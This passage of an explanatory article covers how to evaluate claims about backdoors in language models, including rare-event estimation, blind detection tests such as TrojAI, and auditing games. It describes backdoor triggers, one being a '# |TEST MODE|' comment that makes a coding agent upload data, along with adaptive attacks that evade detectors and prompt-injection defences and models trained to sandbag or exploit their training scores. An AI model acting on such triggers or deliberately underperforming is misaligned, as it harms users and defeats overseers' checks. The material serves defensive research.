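The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would make the penalty infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which a tester with a real model would not have.

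*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without this adjustment. Importance sampling often found no successful inputs for the rarest outputs, so it gave an estimate of zero. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs.

They also developed a method that breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

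1. Fit a probability distribution to the activations from ordinary inputs, and draw a sample from it.
2. Score each set of activations by how close it comes to producing the target token.
3. Discard those with the lowest scores, copy the rest, and randomly move the copies without letting their scores fall below the threshold.
4. Repeat until the target token wins, then multiply together the shares that survived each round.

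If 10% survive each of nine rounds, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. The method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more across target tokens. It beat or roughly tied with QLD when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. QLD did better when the scoring penalized underestimates much more heavily, because it tends to overestimate. A tester mainly worried about missing a backdoor might therefore prefer QLD.

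The new method's accuracy depends on how well the fitted distribution describes extreme activations, and the method may count activations that no real text could produce. The true values were also uncertain for the rarest outputs. For an output with a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion samples contain only about four successes, so the standard error is about 48%. Parulekar and Liu do not treat their estimates as certified limits.

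### Forecasting rare behaviour from the worst queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study larger models and more realistic requests. For each query, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. This probability can be well above zero even if a single test answer is harmless. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest probability in a larger deployment.

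The method converts each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and assumes that among the highest scores

ln(share of queries with a score above ψ) = aψ + b

It estimates a and b from the ten highest scores and extends the line. For example, suppose −ln p is 10 (a probability of 0.005%) for the query at the top 1% and 5 (0.7%) for the query at the top 0.1%. If −ln p continues to halve with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 1.25 for the worst query in 100,000, or a probability of about 29%.

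The researchers tested this on Claude models with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

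Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer or keyword, which is only a rough guide to whether the model would give useful instructions. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Because it uses only ten scores, its forecasts can vary considerably between test sets.

### Would these methods reveal a backdoor?

Neither Wu and Hilton nor Parulekar and Liu tested planted backdoors, and Jones and colleagues forecast misuse of ordinary models. Researchers could test the methods by planting a backdoor and putting its trigger in a known, tiny share of inputs, which would let them calculate the true probability.

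Forecasting from the worst queries seems poorly suited to backdoors. It relies on risk rising smoothly from common queries to rare ones, but an exact trigger can raise the probability of an upload from almost zero to almost one. If none of the test sessions contains anything like the trigger, this jump can't be predicted from their ten highest scores. Backdoors that respond partly to strings similar to the trigger would be easier to predict.

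Wu and Hilton suggest another approach for models that might behave well only during testing. The tester would choose a distribution broad enough to include every possible deployment input, then estimate the probability of a catastrophic action. The definition of catastrophe would have to exclude anything the model might do by accident.

For a backdoor with a five-token trigger, this distribution could be uniform over the 10²⁵ five-token strings counted earlier. If only one of them worked, the method would have to distinguish a probability of 10⁻²⁵ from zero. The benchmark stops at 10⁻⁹, and its outputs are single tokens, whereas an upload command contains many tokens.

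A very low estimate may also be correct without ruling out an attack. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of its probability, 2⁻²⁵⁶. Likewise, random text would almost never contain a valid signature for a signature backdoor, but the attacker could produce one at will.

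## What evidence should a claim about a backdoor have to supply?

Statistical methods can show how precisely an experiment measured a rate, but not whether it tested the attacks that matter. Some researchers want to settle that question with formal definitions and proofs, while others put more trust in determined attempts to break a defence.

### Proofs or stronger attacks?

Goldwasser and colleagues argue that without formal definitions, research on backdoors can turn into "cat-and-mouse games". One group publishes a detector, another publishes an attack that evades it, and someone improves the detector, but nobody learns whether reliable detection is possible. A proof can settle that question for a stated kind of attack. The signature backdoor, for example, shows that no practical number of queries can rule out every backdoor, so developers have no reason to wait for a black-box test that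 would.

Advocates of an approach called guaranteed safe AI want proofs that help the defender. They would describe mathematically which outcomes count as harmful and how the system's surroundings behave, then prove that the system avoids those outcomes. The best argument for this approach is that a proof covers every input within its scope, including triggers too rare to appear in any feasible number of tests.

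Critics reply that users may misunderstand those limits. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Position* about certified defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. They argue that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging these certificates, and that the word "guaranteed" can lead users to expect more security than they get. A developer could likewise expect too much from a certificate that covers only the fine-tuning data, if the supplied weights already contained a backdoor.

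Supporters of proofs can answer that a theorem at least comes with explicit assumptions, so readers can check whether they hold. Experimenters often don't state the assumptions behind their results.

The best argument for experiments is that determined attackers have broken defences that had seemed to work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences for language models, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. But the researchers accept that no experiment can prove a defence robust. At best, an experiment shows that skilled people tried hard to break the defence and failed, and a later attacker might still succeed.

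Developers of language models must mostly rely on experiments for now, because existing proofs do not cover the models they use. They can still state a claim as precisely as a theorem by specifying what the attacker controls, what the defender can see and what counts as success. Other researchers can then refute the claim with a single counterexample, which is hard to do if the claim is only that a defence is "effective".

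### Claiming that a backdoor survives

The claim that a backdoor can survive reuse is the easiest to support, because one good example is enough. The study should state which data or weights the attacker controlled, what the attacker knew about the developer's plans, and every training step that followed. Without these details, readers might apply the result to a much harder situation. For example, they might assume that an attack that worked with the developer's own data would also work for an attacker who had to guess what that data was.

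The study also needs a clean model trained in the same way, to show whether the training or the trigger text itself can produce the target behaviour without a backdoor. Kurita and colleagues' clean model, for example, mislabelled a few reviews that contained the triggers. If the clean model had different data or fewer updates, those differences could explain why the two models behave differently. For distillation, researchers should also train a student without the suspect teacher.

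Negative controls rule out the possibility that the model responds to anything unusual in the prompt. The choice of control strings can change the conclusion. Sumit and colleagues tested Qwen teachers that refused after the sentence "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate". They compared this trigger with three sentences about outside circumstances, such as the available meeting rooms, and three about the form of the reply, such as a request for numbered steps. The teachers' selectivity was 0.17 against the sentences about circumstances and 0.93 against those about the reply. With only the sentences about the reply as controls, the trigger would have seemed very precise. Controls should therefore include strings as close to the trigger as possible.

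Testing the trigger in several positions guards against concluding that a backdoor is gone when the trigger was only in the wrong place. Sumit and colleagues trained Gemma student models with the trigger at the end of instructions. These models rarely responded to the trigger in the middle of an instruction, but refused 85% to 88% of instructions that ended with it. Someone who tested only the middle position would have concluded that distillation had mostly removed the backdoor.

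Repeating the training with several random seeds helps show whether a result depends on one unusual run. Researchers should report the result of every run, since an average can hide a backdoor that survives completely in one model and disappears in another.

*Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) measures several of the quantities that such a claim needs. It covers three models with 8 to 12 billion weights and compares the new attack with five earlier ones. For each attack, it measures success before and after various defences, the false triggering rate, and the model's score on a general knowledge test. That score also matters for claims that a backdoor survives, because a developer would probably discard a badly damaged model before its backdoor could do harm.

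### Claiming that a defence removes a backdoor

Anyone who claims to have removed a backdoor first has to show that it worked before the defence and that the test could still have detected it afterwards. Sumit and colleagues had to discard an early set of Gemma results because their software did not recognise the names of some saved weights and loaded random numbers in their place without warning. If this happened in a test of a defence, the model would stop showing the target behaviour and the defence would appear to have worked.

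They then added a check before each new experiment. A teacher had to give the fixed refusal on at least 80% of triggered instructions and at most 20% of clean ones. Every teacher passed, giving the refusal on at least 99% of triggered instructions and at most 0.5% of clean ones.

A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may fail against an adaptive attack, designed by someone who has studied the defence. Nasr and colleagues tested defences against jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers, and prompt injections, in which the model follows instructions planted in text from elsewhere. They did not test backdoor defences.

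Most of the automated attacks used a loop in which a program proposed prompts, scored them against the defended system and used the scores to write better ones. A defence called Spotlighting, which marks trusted text with special symbols, had allowed as few as 1% of a standard set of prompt injections to succeed. The automated search raised this to more than 95%. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four filters that screen prompts let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.

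Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 participants together succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, compared with 69% for the automated search. An evaluation that uses only automated attacks may therefore still overstate a defence's strength.

These success rates do not apply directly to backdoors. Someone attempting a jailbreak can try thousands of prompts on a finished system, while a backdoor attacker usually has to plant the backdoor before the developer applies the defence. But if the defence is published, the attacker can run it on a private copy of the model, check whether the trigger still works, and retrain the model if it does not. In a fair test of a backdoor defence, researchers would allow this and report how many training runs the attacker had.

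A claim about a backdoor should state what the attacker knows. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes BEAT, a detector that combines each incoming prompt with a probe, a harmful request the model would normally refuse. If the refusal disappears, the prompt probably contains a trigger. To defeat BEAT, the researchers planted a backdoor that left the refusal intact for that particular probe. The detector's AUROC fell to 42%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

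The researchers consider this attacker unrealistic because a defender can choose from an almost unlimited number of probes. That is reasonable if each developer picks a secret probe after receiving the model, but not if developers copy the probe in the published code. A better test would give the attacker the method but not the specific probe.

Secrecy alone may not be enough, however. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON, a defence against prompt injection that also relies on a hidden prompt. Their search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full information.

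A defence may fail against kinds of attack that its designers never considered, even if the attacker knows nothing about the defence. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) used a language model agent to write natural-sounding triggers and poisoned examples. Two removal methods, CleanGen and CROW, performed poorly when the target was a biased recommendation or a false statement, because the harmful outputs had no fixed wording. Researchers should therefore reserve some families of triggers and target behaviours for the final test of a defence.

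Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that most relied on a few old attacks and small image datasets. They write in their introduction that researchers almost never test defences against adaptive attackers, but they count about 58% of the papers as considering one. The more serious problem may be how weak or narrow those tests are.

A set of about 2,800 experiments on image models included a defence that left a simple attack working on 93.8% of triggered images. This shows that testing a defence only against difficult attacks is not enough to establish that it stops simple ones.

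**Lost capability.** A defence can also stop a backdoor by ruining the model. When Abad and colleagues tested defences on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, only one almost eliminated the attacks while keeping accuracy high. The others either left the attacks working or reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Fewer than half of the papers they surveyed reported accuracy on clean inputs.

Developers will usually apply a defence without knowing whether the model contains a backdoor, so a study should also measure the defence's effect on clean models. Most of the surveyed papers did not discuss this.

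A triggered prompt may fail for reasons other than the defence. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails, separate programs that screen requests before they reach a model. A refusal can come from the guardrail or from the model's own safety training, but published results usually count the two together.

The researchers separated them by looking for the guardrail's standard refusal message. The study used one guardrail, two models and 100 harmful requests in each test. The requests were disguised, for example as programming exercises.

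| What the guardrail received | Blocked by guardrail | Refused by model | Guardrail's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request, without the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

A real guardrail would not receive the original request in the last row, because the attacker sends only the disguised version. Some evaluation software supplies the original anyway, which makes the guardrail look much better than it is.

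In another test, two guardrails protecting the same model seemed almost equally safe, because 100 of 100 requests were refused with one and 91 of 100 with the other. The first guardrail had produced 99 of the 100 refusals, but the second had produced none of the 91 because it could read only text and the requests were in images.

The same confusion could easily arise when a backdoor's target behaviour is to answer harmful requests, although Zhang and colleagues did not study backdoors. Researchers can avoid it by running the same triggered prompts on the same model with and without the defence. Counting how many refusals came from the guardrail and how many from the model is not enough, because the model alone might have refused every request that the guardrail blocked.

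Researchers who claim to have removed a backdoor should also test the model after further ordinary training, and after any merging or quantisation the developer plans, to rule out a defence that only suppressed the behaviour. They should give a clean model the same extra training so that they can tell a returning backdoor from a general loss of safety.

### Claiming that a model has no backdoor

A developer who says that a model contains no backdoor usually means that a detector found none. The value of this result to a customer depends on how often the detector catches the backdoors that attackers would really use.

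Suppose 1% of supplied models contain a backdoor, and a detector flags 90% of these and 5% of clean models. A model that passes has about a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor. If attackers designed their backdoors to evade the detector and it catches only 10% of them, the chance is about 0.95%, almost the same as the 1% before the test. Nobody knows the true share of backdoored models, but the comparison holds for any small share.

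A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting. Even with the better detector, only about 15% of flagged models would contain a backdoor, and the rest would be false alarms. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* handles this well by measuring how many triggered prompts BEAT catches when it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones.

Researchers can estimate these rates fairly with blind tests, in which one team plants the behaviour and another searches for it without knowing which models contain it. This stops the searchers from choosing settings or prompts that work only because they know the answer.

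#### The TrojAI programme

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a programme of blind tests run by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. From 2020, its evaluators trained 19,264 models for tasks from image recognition to writing text, and planted backdoors in about half. Research teams submitted detection software to be tested on hidden models. The US standards institute NIST ran the software without internet access. Because teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, they might have gradually tuned their software to the hidden models. In most rounds, NIST kept another hidden set to check for this.

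In a 2024 evaluation round on large language models, four teams submitted backdoor detectors that scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0. Every trigger in that round's backdoored models had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later ran the four detectors on models with weaker backdoors, performance fell to roughly random guessing in the worst case.

The original test and the follow-up each used only 12 language models, so these results are imprecise. The result was more reassuring in an earlier round with 240 hidden models that answered questions about a text, where weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than 0.05. The two rounds suggest that a detection claim should state how strong the planted backdoors were, since an attacker might accept a backdoor that works only some of the time.

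How the evaluators made the models also affected how hard the backdoors were to detect. If all the models in a test are fine-tuned from one known original, a detector can subtract the original weights and look for odd changes. A customer with an unfamiliar model may have no original weights to subtract. The programme trained models from scratch where it could, but this was too expensive for large language models.

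Reese and colleagues found that ordinary training can teach a clean model accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. Detectors sometimes mistook these shortcuts for planted triggers, which caused some of the false alarms. A detector's test set therefore needs a varied group of clean models, including some with such shortcuts.

The programme also showed why detectors need negative controls. Evaluators trained linear probes to recognise when a language model's backdoor was active. When the clean examples contained nothing like the trigger, the probes did well even on the model's input, before any layer had processed it. They had probably learned only to spot the trigger string. When the clean examples contained a false trigger, probes on the input did no better than chance, while probes on later layers worked well. Only the result with false triggers is good evidence that a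 probe can detect the backdoor's effect inside the model.

Finding an input that produces the backdoor behavior is easier than recovering the planted trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition in which entrants were given the harmful target texts and asked to find the triggers. They were much better at finding strings that produced the targets than at recovering the planted ones. Anyone who reports that a search "found the trigger" should therefore state whether it recovered the planted trigger or found another string that produces the same target.

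#### Auditing games

TrojAI tested software that ran without human help. In an auditing game, people investigate a model with whatever tools and access the rules allow. According to *AuditBench* (2026), three of four teams in a 2025 game by Marks and colleagues discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers.

A later game used models trained to sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. *AuditBench* reports that black-box access was not enough to identify them. These hidden behaviours differ from a backdoor with a secret trigger, so the games are only indirect evidence of how well investigators would find one.

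*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges that its sandbagging game, with ten specially trained models and one team of investigators, was too small to estimate a detection rate. The same team could not repeat the game once it knew the answers. Some methods looked promising when the researchers tried them afterwards, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that these later results are not strong evidence that the methods would have succeeded in the blind game.

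*AuditBench* is a collection of models with different hidden behaviours, meant to make such comparisons repeatable by letting researchers test many investigative tools on the same models. A model that reveals its hidden behaviour when asked is too easy to catch, so the researchers trained these models to resist direct questions, some more strongly than others. As with any public benchmark, developers may gradually tune their tools to it, so a developer who wants to claim that a new model is clean should also commission a fresh blind test.

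Even a detector with excellent results in blind tests cannot show that a model has no backdoor of any kind. The developer should say which triggers, target behaviours and attack methods the tests covered, and report how well the detector did on each.

### What official guidance asks for

The TrojAI report recommends that organisations using AI in important systems have a dedicated team or certification body test models before deployment, check where data and models came from, filter inputs, and monitor models in use. It advises against relying on any single safeguard and warns that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

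These recommendations describe what an organisation should do but set no standard for the results. They do not specify how many attacks a test should include, what false alarm rate is acceptable, or whether the attackers should know the defence. An organisation could follow all of them and still use a detector that works only on old attacks.

The programme's own tests were more demanding. They included clean models and hidden test data, and they specified the threat, in which a customer receives a finished model and examines it with automated tools. In the backdoor-removal rounds, the evaluators combined the drop in attack success and the model's remaining accuracy into one score. Reese and colleagues leave adaptive triggers, cryptographic backdoors and proofs of complete removal to future research.

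A developer might also need this evidence for a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer could use the TrojAI recommendations to help decide which topics to cover, but would still have to set and justify the attack conditions and acceptable error rates for that use. A 5% false alarm rate may be tolerable when screening a few downloaded models, but not when false alarms would interrupt a coding agent thousands of times a day.

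### Grading a claim

Suppose a company plants the `# |TEST MODE|` backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter coding agent to test whether fine-tuning removes it. The company then announces, "Fine-tuning removed the backdoor: 0 of 100 triggered prompts succeeded."

The announcement does not even show that the backdoor worked beforehand. Suppose the company's records show that the comment caused an upload in 97 of the same 100 sessions before fine-tuning. They also show that the comment always appeared at the end of the first file the agent opened, that the company planted the backdoor by ordinary poisoning, and that it ran the fine-tuning once.

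| Requirement | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The backdoor worked before the defence | 97 of 100 sessions | Met |
| Stated attacker and pipeline | Ordinary poisoning, then one fine-tuning run | Partly met; the data and training settings are missing |
| Clean model with identical training | None | Missing; needed to judge any loss of capability |
| Negative controls | None | Missing; similar comments might still work |
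| Several positions and seeds | One of each | Not met |
| Unseen and adaptive attacks | None | Missing; a prepared backdoor might survive |
| Further training | None | Missing; the behaviour might return |
| False triggering and capability | None | Missing; the agent might no longer work properly |

The evidence supports the claim that attack success fell sharply for one comment in one position, but not that the backdoor was "removed". The company could fill several gaps with little extra work by testing the same model with the comment in other places, with similar comments, and on ordinary coding tasks. Planting a backdoor designed to survive fine-tuning would take more work, but it would reveal more about the risk from a capable attacker.

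Until the company has done this work, it could accurately write:

> We planted a backdoor in one 7-billion-weight coding agent by ordinary poisoning. Before fine-tuning, the trigger comment, placed at the end of the first file, caused an upload in 97 of 100 sessions. After one fine-tuning run, it caused none in the same 100 sessions. If these sessions are representative, the remaining success rate for this comment in this position is probably below 3%. We have not tested other positions, similar comments, backdoors designed to survive fine-tuning, or the effects of further training. We also have not measured whether the agent still codes as well.
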